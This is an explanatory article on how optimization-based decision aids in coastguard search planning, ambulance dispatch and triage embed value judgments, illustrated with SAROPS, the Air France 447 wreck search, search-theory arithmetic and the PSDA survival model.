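# Optimization-based decision aids in search and rescue, ambulance dispatch and triage

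## What these decision aids do and where values enter them

Coastguards, ambulance services and hospitals use decision aids when there is not enough help for everyone. A decision aid is software that recommends an action, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. An optimization-based aid scores many possible actions on one scale and recommends the best it finds. Some triage aids instead lead the user through fixed questions, but their designers chose those questions to serve an aim, so the same analysis applies to them.

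The decisions are ordinary. A mission coordinator, who plans and directs a search and rescue case, has one helicopter to search for a fishing boat that is hours overdue with one person aboard, and does not know where that person is. An ambulance dispatcher has one free vehicle and two callers, one with chest pain and the other on the kitchen floor since a fall two hours ago. The dispatcher knows where the callers are but not how ill they are, and sending the vehicle to either of them leaves its district without cover for the next caller. A medic arrives alone at a road crash where five people are hurt, and can see all of them but can treat only one at a time.

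The mathematics behind the search aids dates from the Second World War. According to Frost and Stone's *Review of Search Theory* (2001), a US Navy research group began the work in 1942 in response to German submarines in the Atlantic, and Bernard Koopman, who joined a year later, supplied the basic probability theory. The US Coast Guard turned it into a method for hand calculation around 1957, and the theory entered the first US National Search and Rescue Manual in 1959, according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*. The Coast Guard computerized the hand method about 1970. Its Computer-Assisted Search Planning system (CASP), which followed in 1974, was its first to simulate where a missing object might have gone. Kratzke, Stone and Frost, in *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (2010), call CASP the service's first computerized planning system, although the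 earlier program had already automated the sums that officers had done on paper. CASP's successor, SAROPS, has been in use since 2007.

### Objectives, constraints and proxies

Koopman described a search problem by four elements, which Frost and Stone list: a map of where the object might be, a function that relates search effort to the chance of detection, a limit on the effort available, and a criterion, which is to maximize the probability of finding the object. Only the criterion expresses an aim. It is the objective function, the quantity an optimizing program tries to make as large or as small as possible. The limit on effort is a constraint, a condition that every recommended action must meet. In symbols, the program looks for

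maximize f(a), over all actions a in A

where f is the objective function and A is the set of actions that the constraints allow. For a search, f is the probability of success (POS). In a single area, POS equals the probability that the object is there (the probability of containment, POC) times the probability that the search detects it if it is (the probability of detection, POD).

Designers often cannot measure the outcome that matters in time to act on it, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Ambulance services care about survival and suffering, but they measure response time, which depends on when the clock starts. Under SECAmb's *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), the rulebook of the South East Coast Ambulance Service in England, the official clock for most calls starts when the call-taker decides how urgent the call is, when a dispatcher allocates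 a vehicle, or 240 seconds after the call connects, whichever comes first. The 240 seconds give staff time to pick the right vehicle. However, if the clock starts at 240 seconds and the ambulance arrives 18 minutes later, the patient has waited 22 minutes but the recorded response time is 18 minutes.

A proxy is harmless as long as the action that scores best on it is also the action people would choose based on the real aim. When the two actions differ, the program has a misspecified objective, meaning an objective function whose best solution is not what the people responsible want on reflection.

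### Six places where a value judgment can sit

Values enter most obviously through the choice of what to maximize. In an invented version of the overdue fishing boat case, there is a 0.6 probability that the person is still aboard, drifting in a northern area, and a 0.4 probability that the person is in the water further south. Boats are easier to spot than swimmers, so one helicopter sortie has a probability of detection (POD) of 0.8 for the boat and 0.4 for the swimmer. The probability of success (POS) is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in the north and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the south, so a program that maximizes POS sends the helicopter north.

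Now bring in survival. Someone aboard the boat will be alive whenever the helicopter comes. Someone in the water has, say, a 0.9 chance of being alive during the first sortie and 0.2 during the second. If the helicopter can fly twice, once to each area, the order matters:

| Order | Chance of finding the person | Chance of finding the person alive |
|---|---|---|
| North, then south | 0.64 | 0.48 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.512 |
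| South, then north | 0.64 | 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.48 = 0.624 |

Frost and Stone write that the more appropriate goal in rescue work may be to find the person alive. This can mean searching a dangerous area early, even if the person is less likely to be there, and accepting some loss in overall probability of success (POS).

Going south first is better only if there is a second sortie. If fog comes down after the first, flying south will have given a 0.144 chance of a live rescue, compared with 0.48 for flying north. So the time horizon, meaning how far ahead the program counts consequences, can reverse the recommendation even when everyone agrees to maximize live rescues. Kratzke and colleagues write that the SAROPS planner tries to maximize the gain in success probability "for this increment of search". It plans later increments separately, as they come.

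Weights set how much one outcome counts against another. English ambulance services sort calls into categories from 1, the most urgent, to 4. In one example, SECAmb tells its dispatchers to consider a Category 4 call that has waited two hours for a vehicle ahead of a Category 3 call that has waited 30 minutes. In that case, 90 extra minutes of waiting outweigh one step of urgency. This is an implied exchange rate, the weight a recommendation implicitly gives one person's outcome against another's. A program that ranked the same two calls would need it as a number.

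Some weights are probabilities rather than value judgments. SAROPS users, for example, weight the possible scenarios for what happened to a boat, and these weights add up to 1. A coordinator who raised the weight on "in the water" because a swimmer has less time left would be entering a value judgment as if it were a probability. The helicopter might well go to the better place, but the probability map would be wrong from then on, because the program builds each new map on the last.

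Some constraints are physical limits, such as a helicopter's fuel range, but others are policy choices that often look just as fixed. SECAmb, for example, does not routinely let vehicles cross into a neighbouring dispatch area. They cross only for Category 1 and 2 calls that no local vehicle could reach within the standard time, so a Category 3 patient just over the boundary may wait while a nearer ambulance is free. The rule protects the ability to answer the next emergency. In an optimizing program, a hard constraint works like an infinite weight, because no benefit to the waiting patient, however large, can justify an exception. SECAmb's managers evidently do not value local cover infinitely, since once fifteen calls are waiting at a desk, the dispatcher must escalate so that they can review the arrangement.

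A threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no decision. SECAmb's dispatchers should consider sending a single responder in a car when no double-crewed ambulance can reach a Category 2 patient within 18 minutes. A patient whose ambulance is 17 minutes away gets only the ambulance, while one whose ambulance is 19 minutes away may also get a car, which is then unavailable to anyone else. Nothing changes medically at exactly 18 minutes, so someone had to choose the cutoff, and moving it shifts help from one group of callers to another.

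Finally, values enter through the default, which is what happens when information is missing. If staff have not categorized a call within 240 seconds, SECAmb's dispatchers assign a suitable vehicle anyway, on the basis that an unneeded journey does less harm than an unanswered emergency. The US Coast Guard has recently moved the other way. Its officers used to have to assume distress when an alert reached them in certain forms. In February 2026, *ALCOAST 037/26* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026), a message to the whole service, replaced that presumption with an instruction to evaluate each alert and decide how serious it is. Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, presents the change as a way to weigh several factors before committing crews and equipment. Under the old default, the Coast Guard accepted wasted flights in order to miss fewer real emergencies. The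 new default may avoid some of those flights, and it relies more on the officer's judgment when a report contains little information.

### Wrong data, wrong model, wrong objective

In the fishing boat case, the helicopter flies north and finds nothing, and a passing ship later recovers the person's body from the water to the south. Quite different faults could have sent the helicopter north, though to the family it looks as if the computer sent it to the wrong place.

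The data may have been wrong. For example, the coordinator may have given the boat a probability of 0.6 because a yacht had reported a drifting hull in the north, when the hull belonged to another vessel. The program would then have calculated correctly from a false report, and rerunning it with the corrected report might change the recommendation.

The error could also lie in the model, the equations that turn reports into probabilities, even if every report was accurate. Kratzke and colleagues explain that a strong wind carries a life raft a long way, while a person in the water moves mostly with the current. A program that gave swimmers too much wind drift would also wrongly place this swimmer in the north, and better wind readings would not correct the mistake.

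SAROPS can also overestimate the probability of detection (POD), because it treats each leg of a search as an independent chance to see the object. If a swimmer has a 0.3 chance of being visible from each of five legs, the formula puts the chance of missing the swimmer every time at 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which gives a POD of 0.83. But if the glare is the same throughout, so that a swimmer hidden on one leg is hidden on all five, the true POD is only 0.3. The program then records the area as well searched when it is not.

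The objective can be wrong even when the reports are accurate, the drift equations are sound, and 0.6 and 0.4 are the right probabilities given what anyone could have known. The program sends the helicopter north because 0.48 is more than 0.16. The coordinator, who expected to fly twice, would on reflection have preferred the order that gave a 0.624 chance of a live rescue to the one that gave 0.512. More accurate weather data would not have helped. The problem can arise even when a system has information about survival. The system that Kratzke and colleagues describe uses water temperature to estimate survival time, but the planner still maximizes the probability of success (POS).

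One way to tell the faults apart is to imagine that every input and equation has been corrected. If the people responsible would still reject the recommendation, the objective is at fault. A failed search does not by itself show that anything was wrong. A sortie with a probability of success (POS) of 0.48 fails slightly more often than it succeeds, and a coordinator with only one flight available would have been right to send it north. Detecting a wrong objective is harder in practice, when operators cannot correct everything else first.

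### From advice to automatic assignment

The effect of a misspecified objective depends partly on how much the aid decides. Search-planning aids are largely advisory. Richardson, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Early maritime applications of particle filtering*, describe the output of the 1974 system as planning advice, and Kratzke and colleagues call the SAROPS planner's output "suggestions". One practical reason to treat the output as advice is that the planner may not find the best plan. It tries combinations of search rectangles until its time runs out or the user stops it, and the result is a local maximum, meaning that small changes do not improve the plan but a quite different one might be better. Koopman also held that the practical limits on a real search are too many and too irregular for any formula, so an officer has to adapt the computed plan to what crews can do.

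Similarly, a triage card or app gives a medic a colour or a number, which the medic can set aside after looking at the patient.

Ambulance dispatch covers a wider range, from software that only advises dispatchers to software that sends vehicles automatically. For most calls, SECAmb's software suggests vehicles, and the trust tells dispatchers to read the suggestions alongside the map and ask crews for arrival times where traffic or weather might matter. For Category 1 calls, such as cardiac arrests, the software allocates a vehicle itself, and the dispatcher reviews the allocation and amends it if necessary. Under an NHS England requirement, dispatch software should also automatically send the nearest available ambulance to Category 2 calls, which can include strokes, heart attacks and sepsis.

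Automatic dispatch is attractive because it could save time, though the gain so far is small. According to HTN's *South East Coast Ambulance Service progress on data platform, cloud, AI, auto-dispatch*, a trade-press report on the trust's plans for 2026/27, SECAmb hopes automatic dispatch will cut the time needed to allocate a crew to a Category 2 call by a minute. At the time of the report, it had saved 11 seconds.

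The rule "send the nearest available ambulance" is one of the simplest objective functions. It minimizes the distance to the current patient and ignores the loss of cover in the area the ambulance leaves. This is close to SECAmb's stated policy, which puts responding to patients ahead of area cover. For a service that ranked these priorities differently, the same objective would be misspecified, and with automatic assignment a crew could set off before a dispatcher had reviewed the decision.

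## How a search planner decides where to look

A search can fail because the crew looks in the wrong place, or because it passes over the right place and sees nothing. The probability of containment (POC) and the probability of detection (POD) keep these two risks apart. An example in the US Coast Guard's 2022 search and rescue manual gives an area a POC of 50% and a search of that area a POD of 78%, so

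POS = POC × POD = 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.39

The probability of success (POS) is 39%. The POD sounds more reassuring, but it describes only how thorough the search is. A perfect search of an empty area has a POD of 100% and finds nobody. (In February 2026 the U.S. Coast Guard issued an interim revision of the manual and moved its current instructional material to an internal website.)

### After a search that finds nothing

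Suppose the crew in the manual's example comes back without a sighting. Either the person was in the area and the crew missed them, which had a probability of 0.50 × 0.22 = 0.11, or the person was somewhere else, which had a probability of 0.50. Nothing else fits an empty-handed return, so the area's new probability is its share of the total:

new POC = 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.50) = 0.18

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In general, the new POC is POC × (1 − POD) / (1 − POC × POD). In this example, the probability that the person is elsewhere rises from 50% to 82%, and the probability for each unsearched place rises by the same proportion.

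A second, equally thorough search of the same area would have a POS of only 0.18 × 0.78, or 14%. The two searches together would have a 48% chance of success, and further repeats could never raise that above 50%, because the area held only half the probability to begin with.

The revised probability is only as accurate as the POD used to calculate it. If haze had cut the real POD to 50%, the area's revised probability should have been 33%. A coordinator who still entered 78% would lower it to 18% and might send the next aircraft to the wrong area.

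### Turning flying hours into a POD

To estimate a probability of detection (POD), a planner starts with a lateral range curve, which gives the chance that a crew sees the object on one straight pass, depending on how close the pass comes. The area under this curve is the sweep width. For example, a helicopter crew might have a 0.8 chance of seeing a life raft up to half a nautical mile away on either side, a 0.4 chance between half a mile and a mile, and no chance beyond that. The sweep width would be 2 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.2 nautical miles. For planning purposes, the crew is as effective as one that sees everything in a strip 1.2 miles wide and nothing outside it.

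The swept area is the sweep width times the speed times the searching time. The helicopter flies at 90 knots for two hours, but the Coast Guard counts only 85% of that time, to allow for turns and investigating sightings. The useful track is therefore 153 miles long. With a sweep width of 1.2 miles, the swept area is 153 × 1.2, or about 184 square miles.

The crew can concentrate this effort or spread it out. Search aircraft usually fly parallel legs, and the distance between neighbouring legs is the track spacing. Writing z for the swept area and A for the area of the rectangle, the exponential detection function gives

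POD = 1 − e^(−z/A)

The formula assumes that the track is cut into n short pieces, which are scattered at random over the rectangle. Each piece has a z/(nA) chance of covering the object, so the chance that all of them miss is (1 − z/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−z/A) as the pieces get shorter. Evenly spaced legs overlap less than random pieces do, so the formula usually gives a cautious estimate for a well-flown pattern, provided that the sweep width is right.

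| Track spacing (nautical miles) | Area searched (square miles) | POD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 92 | 86% |
| 1.2 | 184 | 63% |
| 2.4 | 367 | 39% |

By this formula, reaching the manual's 78% would require a spacing of 0.8 miles. Halving the spacing from 1.2 to 0.6 miles doubles the effort on each square mile but raises the POD by only about a third, because much of the extra flying goes over water where the crew would already have seen the raft.

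### Dividing effort between two areas

These diminishing returns are the reason why a planner should not always put everything into the likeliest place. Take two areas of equal size, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and let one unit of effort be enough to sweep an area equal to one of them. With two units available, z₁ for the likelier area and z₂ for the other,

POS = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−z₁)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−z₂)), where z₁ + z₂ = 2

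A little more effort in the likelier area adds to the POS at a rate of 0.7e^(−z₁), and in the other area at a rate of 0.3e^(−z₂). Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, calls this a "rate of return". If one rate is higher, moving effort there improves the plan, so at the best split the two rates are equal:

0.7e^(−z₁) = 0.3e^(−z₂), which gives z₁ − z₂ = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

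Together with z₁ + z₂ = 2, this gives z₁ = 1.42 and z₂ = 0.58.

| Effort in the 70% area | Effort in the 30% area | POS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 1.42 | 0.58 | 66.3% |

In this example, sending all the effort to the likelier area is worse than ignoring the probabilities and splitting it evenly. The best split happens to be close to 70:30 with this budget, but it changes with the amount of effort available. With less than 0.85 units, all of it should go to the likelier area, because the rate of return there stays above the other area's. With ten units, the best split is nearly even, at 5.42 to 4.58.

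The rule is consistent with Bayes' rule. If the search with two units fails, each area then has a probability of exactly 50%, and any further effort should be split evenly. A planner who had only one unit on each of two days would therefore end up with the same totals as one who planned both days at once. This holds when the object stays put and the only aim is to find it, but it can fail when the object drifts or the person's chance of survival is falling.

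Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, state the same problem for any number of cells. If p(j) is the probability that the object is in cell j, and b_j(z) is the probability that z hours of searching there would find it, the planner looks for the hours z_j that

maximize Σ p(j) × b_j(z_j), subject to Σ z_j ≤ T

where T is the number of hours available. In this form, effort can go anywhere in any amount. Real aircraft have to fly from one place to the next and search in patterns that a crew can follow, which makes the problem much harder.

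### From reports to rectangles in SAROPS

SAROPS simulates both the drifting and the flying. Kratzke and colleagues describe its two main parts, a simulator that builds the probability map and a planner that places the aircraft and ships on it.

Reports about a missing boat often contradict each other, so the user starts by sorting them into scenarios that are each consistent. In one scenario, the boat might break down at its last known position. In another, it might reach the fishing grounds and get into trouble on the way home. The user gives each scenario a weight, and the simulator creates 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 particles for it. Each particle is one possible path of the boat and has a probability. Every scenario has the same number of particles, so particles in a more heavily weighted scenario have higher probabilities.

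To simulate a voyage, the simulator draws random points in the areas the boat meant to pass through and connects them. If it drew the points independently, about half of the paths would cross from one side of the route to the other, and traffic would appear to bunch up halfway. The designers therefore linked the points so that a boat that starts on the right tends to stay on the right. A setting in the code, which can range from −1 to 1, controls how strong this tendency is. In 2010 it was set to 0.7.

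The simulator then picks the time when each boat got into distress. Without other information, every moment of the voyage is equally likely. The user can also mark a hazard, such as a stretch of rough water, and give it an intensity of 1, 3, 5 or 10. If a ten-hour voyage includes one hour in rough water, the chance that the trouble began there is 10% when no hazard is marked. An intensity of 10 makes that hour ten times as likely as any other, which raises the chance to 10/19, or 53%. An intensity of 5 would raise it to 36%, so the user's choice of intensity can change a large part of the map.

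Each particle starts to drift at the moment of distress. The user enters how likely it is that the person ended up in, for example, a raft rather than the water. The simulator moves each particle with the current and adds a push from the wind that depends on the type of object. It also adds random errors to the forecast currents and winds, which spread the particles out over time. Like real forecast errors, these persist for a while, and their correlation falls to one half after an hour.

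When a search fails, the simulator applies Bayes' rule to every particle. It calculates how close each leg of the search came to the particle, uses the lateral range curve to find the chance that each leg missed it, multiplies those chances together and reduces the particle's probability accordingly. This can change the most likely scenario as well as the most likely location. Suppose a raft and a swimmer are equally probable in the searched area, and the PODs are 0.9 for the raft and 0.3 for the swimmer. After a failed search, the chance that the object is a raft falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. The map then shifts towards the places where a swimmer would have drifted.

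The planner takes this map and the list of available aircraft and ships. It starts the first unit's rectangle on the most probable cell, then adds or removes rows and columns as long as the POS, estimated with the exponential function above, improves. It places the other units in turn. It then switches to the more exact leg-by-leg calculation, adjusts each rectangle in one of twelve ways, and keeps the changes that improve the POS. When no adjustment improves it further, the planner moves one rectangle somewhere quite different and refines the plan again. To save time, it tests these changes on a sample of about 1,500 particles and scores only the final plan on all of them. Rectangles for different aircraft may not overlap, and each unit must follow equally spaced parallel legs.

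Much of what goes into this process is judgment, although the result is a single percentage:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Scenarios and their weights | The user's judgment of the reports |
| Uncertainty about the last position and time | The user's judgment |
| Hazards and their intensity | The user's judgment, from a fixed menu |
| Chances of raft, swimmer or drifting boat | The user's judgment |
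| Winds and currents | Forecast data, with random errors whose size the designers set |
| Lateral range curves | Coast Guard curves for each unit, object and sea state |
| The 85% allowance for turns and sightings | A Coast Guard rule |
| How far boats keep to one side of their route | A setting in the code |

More particles make the calculation more precise, but they don't improve the user's judgments. If the user gives the true scenario a weight of 10%, it will still have a weight of 10% with 10,000 particles.

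### The search for Air France 447

The search for Air France flight 447 shows how much one such judgment can matter. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and all 228 people aboard died. By July 2010 the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had searched for the wreck in two successive years without finding it. It then asked a team that included Stone and Kratzke to build a probability map from all the evidence. The team used a modified version of SAROPS.

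The aircraft had sent its last position automatically, and from the time its messages stopped the BEA concluded that it could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles further. The team gave everything outside that circle a probability of zero. Inside it, they combined three distributions:

| Distribution | Weight |
|---|---|
| Every point in the circle equally likely | 0.35 |
| Clustered around the last position, based on nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising height | 0.35 |
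| Bodies found at sea, drifted backwards to the time of the crash | 0.30 |

The team chose the weights subjectively, in discussion with the BEA, and gave the drift evidence slightly less weight because the currents were so uncertain. Stone and colleagues later thought they should have averaged only the first two distributions, then multiplied the result at each location by the probability that bodies drifting from there would end up where they were found. A weighted average treats the drift evidence as an alternative to the other two scenarios, but the bodies drifted from the wreck whichever of those scenarios was true.

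The team then accounted for the four failed searches. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. The team could not explain why this took so long, so it assumed a 0.7 probability that the search had been ineffective. It gave the sonar searches of the seabed in August 2009 and spring 2010 a POD of 0.9 within the areas covered.

The other failed search was for the aircraft's two beacons, one on each flight recorder, which should send out a sound signal in water. Two ships had listened for 31 days along the planned flight path and heard nothing. The team estimated that the ships had at least a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving a crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it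 was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The team gave the independent case a weight of 0.25 and the other 0.75, which produced a POD of 0.77. They therefore reduced the weight of every location near the ships' tracks to 23% of its previous value, then rescaled the map to add up to 1.

The wreck was in one of those locations. Because the listening ships had heard nothing along the flight path, the water there seemed empty, and the later searches went elsewhere. The sonar search of August 2009 covered an area south of the last known position that the listening ships had not reached. In 2010, two teams searched a rectangle to the north and west, then extended the search to the south and west. Oceanographers had worked out the rectangle from drifting bodies and debris and described it as a 95% confidence zone.

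Stone's team doubted that the beacons had worked, so it made a second map that assumed neither had. This restored the probability assigned to the water along the flight path. The 2011 search started near the centre of the circle and, after a week, found the wreck in a high-probability part of this map, about 14,000 feet down. A recovered beacon made no sound when the BEA tested it with a fully charged battery.

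A simplified calculation shows how the doubt should have grown. It starts with a 50% chance that the wreck lies where the ships listened, a 20% chance that both beacons are dead, and a 90% chance of hearing them if they work. After the silence, the chance that the wreck is in the listened-to water falls to 22%, while the chance that the beacons are dead rises to 31%. If sonar then searches all the other water with a POD of 0.9 and finds nothing, those chances rise to 74% and 58%. Stone and colleagues write that they should have tracked the two questions together in this way. In this simple case, a fixed POD of 0.72 for the listening search would produce the same map, but the analysts would not see that dead beacons had become the most likely explanation.

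The method's share of the credit is less clear. Stone and colleagues argue that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year, but they are judging their own work, and a single success cannot show how often the method would succeed. They also report that the BEA planned the 2011 search with the main map, which used the POD of 0.77, so the discovery does not cleanly test the second map. The calculation does seem to have helped by making the assumption about the beacons explicit, so that someone could question it.

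### Planned and true detection probability

The POS that a planner reports is an average over the places where the object might be, but the object is in only one of them. In the example with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the best plan has a POS of 66%, but the chance of finding the object is 76% if it is in the likelier area and 44% if it is in the other. Hong calls the average the subjective detection probability and the chance at the object's actual location the true detection probability.

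A planner maximizes the subjective detection probability because nobody can calculate the true one during a search. This does not generally maximize the true probability. Hong proved that, under mild conditions, for any probability map there is another map whose optimal plan has a higher true detection probability at every moment of the search. In the example, suppose the object is in the likelier area. If the analysts had given that area 80% instead of 70%, the optimal plan would have put 1.69 units there instead of 1.42, and the true detection probability would have been 82% instead of 76%. If the object is in the other area, the same change lowers it from 44% to 26%.

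The theorem guarantees that a better map exists but gives no way to find it. Hong at first left open whether a cleverer method could maximize the true probability throughout. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) concludes that none can, because the only such plan puts every hour of effort exactly where the object is, which requires already knowing its location.

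The second paper also deals with conflicting evidence. SAROPS users mix their scenarios into one map and plan from that. Hong shows that making a separate plan for each scenario and averaging the plans sometimes gives a higher true detection probability. Suppose one scenario gives the more likely area 90%, another gives it 50%, both have equal weight, and searchers have three units of effort. Averaging the plans raises the true detection probability from 85% to 87% if the object is in the more likely area, and lowers it from 66% to 61% if it is in the other. Planning from the mixed map is still slightly better when judged by that map, so the result is a weak reason to change the practice.

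Maximizing the probability of success (POS) is still a sound objective for the planner. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that objects turn up in 70% areas about 70% of the time, then over many searches this rule finds at least as many objects as any other usable rule. But given Hong's results, a POS of 66% should not be read as a fact about the current search.

Hong proves that the true detection probability of an optimal plan approaches 100% as the search goes on, provided that the object stays put, that enough searching of any place would find it if it were there, and that the map gives its true location some probability. If the map gives that location none, the plan never sends anyone there. Hong says that this happened with the initial model in the search for Malaysia Airlines flight 370. The search for Air France 447 took the same risk by ruling out everywhere beyond the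 40-mile circle, but the wreck was inside it. In SAROPS, a place that no scenario's particles can reach has a probability of zero, however long the search lasts.

### Planners that come with a guarantee

The SAROPS planner stops at a local maximum, and Kratzke and colleagues do not report how far its plans fall short of the best possible. Some recent planners have a proven limit on that shortfall.

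In *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024) study a robot that must search separate places, such as rooftops after a flood, within a time budget that includes travel. If the target is at place i with probability p_i, each search there misses it with probability β_i, and the robot searches there b_i times, the probability of detection is the sum of p_i × (1 − β_i^(b_i)) over all places. Because this probability does not depend on the order of the visits, the best schedule finishes with each place before moving on and takes the shortest route through the chosen places. The hard part is choosing the places. Even when they all lie along a single road, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Chakraborty and colleagues give an exact method for the single-road case that is practical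 for moderate time budgets, and fast methods with performance guarantees for some other versions.

If a planner maximizes the probability of detection within four hours, the order of the search makes no difference, because finding someone in the first hour counts the same as finding them in the fourth. Mugford and Gammell (2025, revised 2026), in *ASAR*, minimize the expected time to detection instead. Their program adds up the probability that the object is still undetected at each step of the flight and looks for the path with the smallest total. Early detections count for more under this objective, so the order of the search matters.

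To limit the number of paths it examines, the program calculates an optimistic score for each unfinished path, as if the aircraft could search the best cell within reach at each remaining step without flying through the cells in between. No real completion of the path can beat that score, so the program can drop the path if its score is worse than that of a complete path already found. The user also sets a tolerance. A tolerance of 1.1 guarantees a total no more than 10% above the minimum, and a tolerance of 1.0 guarantees the minimum itself.

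Mugford and Gammell tested the program on four simulated cases, in the Bay of Fundy, Lake Ontario, the Salish Sea and Arctic waters. With a tolerance of 1.0, its totals were on average 39% lower than those of parallel-track searches drawn up by a certified search planner. They were 3.18% lower than those of a leading approximate method, which builds paths by imitating how ants find food. The exact answers took 0.9 to 35 seconds on an ordinary processor. With a tolerance of 1.1, the program took at most a tenth of a second and came within 1.5% of the minimum on average. In a field trial on Lake Ontario, the team let a manikin drift for an hour, and a drone flying the computed path found it after 150 seconds, within 20% of the forecast time.

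The comparison with the ant method suggests that good approximate planners already come close to the optimum, and that most of the gain comes from giving up the fixed parallel pattern. A small drone can do that more easily than a crewed aircraft. The field trial was a single flight, with no other pattern for comparison. In all the tests, the planner knew where and when the drift had begun, so it didn't have to weigh competing scenarios. The guarantee covers only the calculation from a given map, so it would hold even if the map were wrong, such as one based on the assumption that Air France 447's beacons were working.

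High success rates are also possible without any guarantee. In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling*, Angelis and Boukas (2026) simulate a drone that takes off from a ship to look for someone who has fallen overboard. Their best method, which uses the probability map to choose where to fly, found the person in more than 80% of runs on average, even when the drone started 20 minutes late and its detector had a success rate of only 30%. With such a weak detector, the drone needs several looks at the person, and the result depends on how independent those looks are. The simulated people also drifted under the same wind model the drone used to predict their position, so the test could not reveal errors in that model.

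Mugford and Gammell chose detection time partly because a missing person's chance of survival falls as time passes, so finding people sooner may save more of them. But it may not save more when some of the possible victims are in more danger than others. For the overdue fishing boat, searching north first leaves a 0.52 chance that the person is still missing after one sortie and 0.36 after two, a total of 0.88. Searching south first leaves chances of 0.84 and 0.36, a total of 1.20. A program that minimizes detection time would therefore send the helicopter north first, where the boat would stay afloat anyway, even though searching south first gives a better chance of rescuing the person alive.

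## Survival estimates and the decision to stop searching

As with the overdue fishing boat, maximizing detections does not always save the most lives. Suppose a coastguard has two emergencies and one helicopter that can fly one sortie a day. Four people are drifting in a life raft that will keep them alive through tomorrow. One person from another boat is in the water and will not survive the night. The probability of success (POS) is 0.6 for the raft on either day and 0.3 for the person in the water today.

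| Order | Expected rescues today | Expected rescues tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raft, then swimmer | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Swimmer, then raft | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 2.7 |

A program that maximizes today's POS sends the helicopter to the raft. Counting people instead of objects strengthens that recommendation, because the expected number of people found today is 2.4 at the raft and 0.3 for the swimmer. Planning both days together doesn't help if the program counts detections, because finding the swimmer's body tomorrow then counts as much as finding the swimmer alive today. The program has to plan for both days and count only live rescues.

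Even then, the swimmer should not always come first. The table leaves out a second flight to look for the raft, which would add nothing if the first was certain to find any raft in the area. But suppose the 0.6 is the product of a probability of containment (POC) of 0.75 and a probability of detection (POD) of 0.8. Two flights would then find the raft with a probability of 0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.72, which gives 2.88 expected rescues, compared with 2.7 for going to the swimmer first. The best order depends on how much each extra sortie adds, as well as on how long each group can survive.

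### How PSDA estimates survival time

The US Coast Guard estimates survival time with the Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA). Xu, Amin and Santee built the original version at a US Army research institute and describe it in *Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA)* (2008). Their model represents the body as six cylinders, each with a core and layers of muscle, fat and skin, and connects them through a pool of blood. The user enters ten values, such as height, weight, clothing and water temperature, and the program converts them into the roughly 60 that the model needs.

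The program then keeps an account of the body's heat:

change in stored heat = heat produced − heat lost

The body produces heat through metabolism and shivering, and loses it through the skin and lungs. Shivering fades as the person tires and cools, so the body may then cool faster.

A simplified example, with a constant rate of heat loss, shows how the heat account gives a survival time. An 80 kg person has to lose about 280 kilojoules to cool by 1 °C. If the body loses 100 watts more than it produces, that takes about 47 minutes. Starting from 37 °C, the core reaches 34 °C after 2.3 hours and 28 °C after 7 hours. PSDA reports the time to 34 °C as the functional time, after which the person may no longer be able to think clearly or act to help themselves, and the time to 28 °C as the survival time.

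The Coast Guard's 2022 manual gives 28 °C as the survival threshold, but the 2008 version used 30 °C, which would have cut the survival time in this example to 5.4 hours. Turner, Lewandowski and colleagues (2009), in *Recommendations for the U.S. Coast Guard Survival Prediction Tool*, argued for 25 °C, which would have extended it to 9.3 hours. Their review found reports of death at core temperatures from 15.7 °C to 32 °C, and of one patient who recovered from 13.7 °C. A panel of physiologists could not agree on a threshold. When the team ran PSDA with 25 °C and with 28 °C, the predicted survival times differed by 3.5 to more than 14 hours, depending on the person's sex and clothing. A lower threshold builds a safety margin into the estimate, but a coordinator who sees only the final number may not know this.

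PSDA also calculates when water losses from sweating, breathing and half a litre of urine a day will reach 20% of body weight. This limit matters mainly for people in rafts and disabled boats, who can stay warm enough to survive the cold but still die of thirst.

In warm water, the calculated body temperature may never fall to a fatal level. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, the simulated bodies produced as much heat as they lost once the water temperature reached a point somewhere between 15 °C and 20 °C, depending on sex and clothing. To avoid predicting indefinite survival, the designers capped the estimate for people in the water at 120 hours, a third longer than the longest recorded case of about 90 hours. In warm water, the survival time on the screen can therefore be this cap rather than a result of the heat calculation.

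### What the estimate leaves out

Many people who fall into cold water die long before hypothermia can kill them. Cold shock, an uncontrollable gasping in the first minutes, can make a person inhale water, and cold muscles can soon make it impossible to swim. Xu and colleagues left these dangers out of PSDA, along with injury and starvation, because a planner on shore usually cannot know about them. PSDA assumes that the person has survived all of them and is staying afloat.

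Flotation alone may greatly improve the chance of survival. In *The Coast Guard is constantly refining its crucial drift calculations*, a report in the boating magazine Soundings, the physiologist Mike Tipton says that people wearing a flotation device were eight times more likely to survive. Part of that difference may arise because people who wear one are also more careful in other ways. Still, PSDA would predict the same survival time for two otherwise identical people even if only one had a lifejacket.

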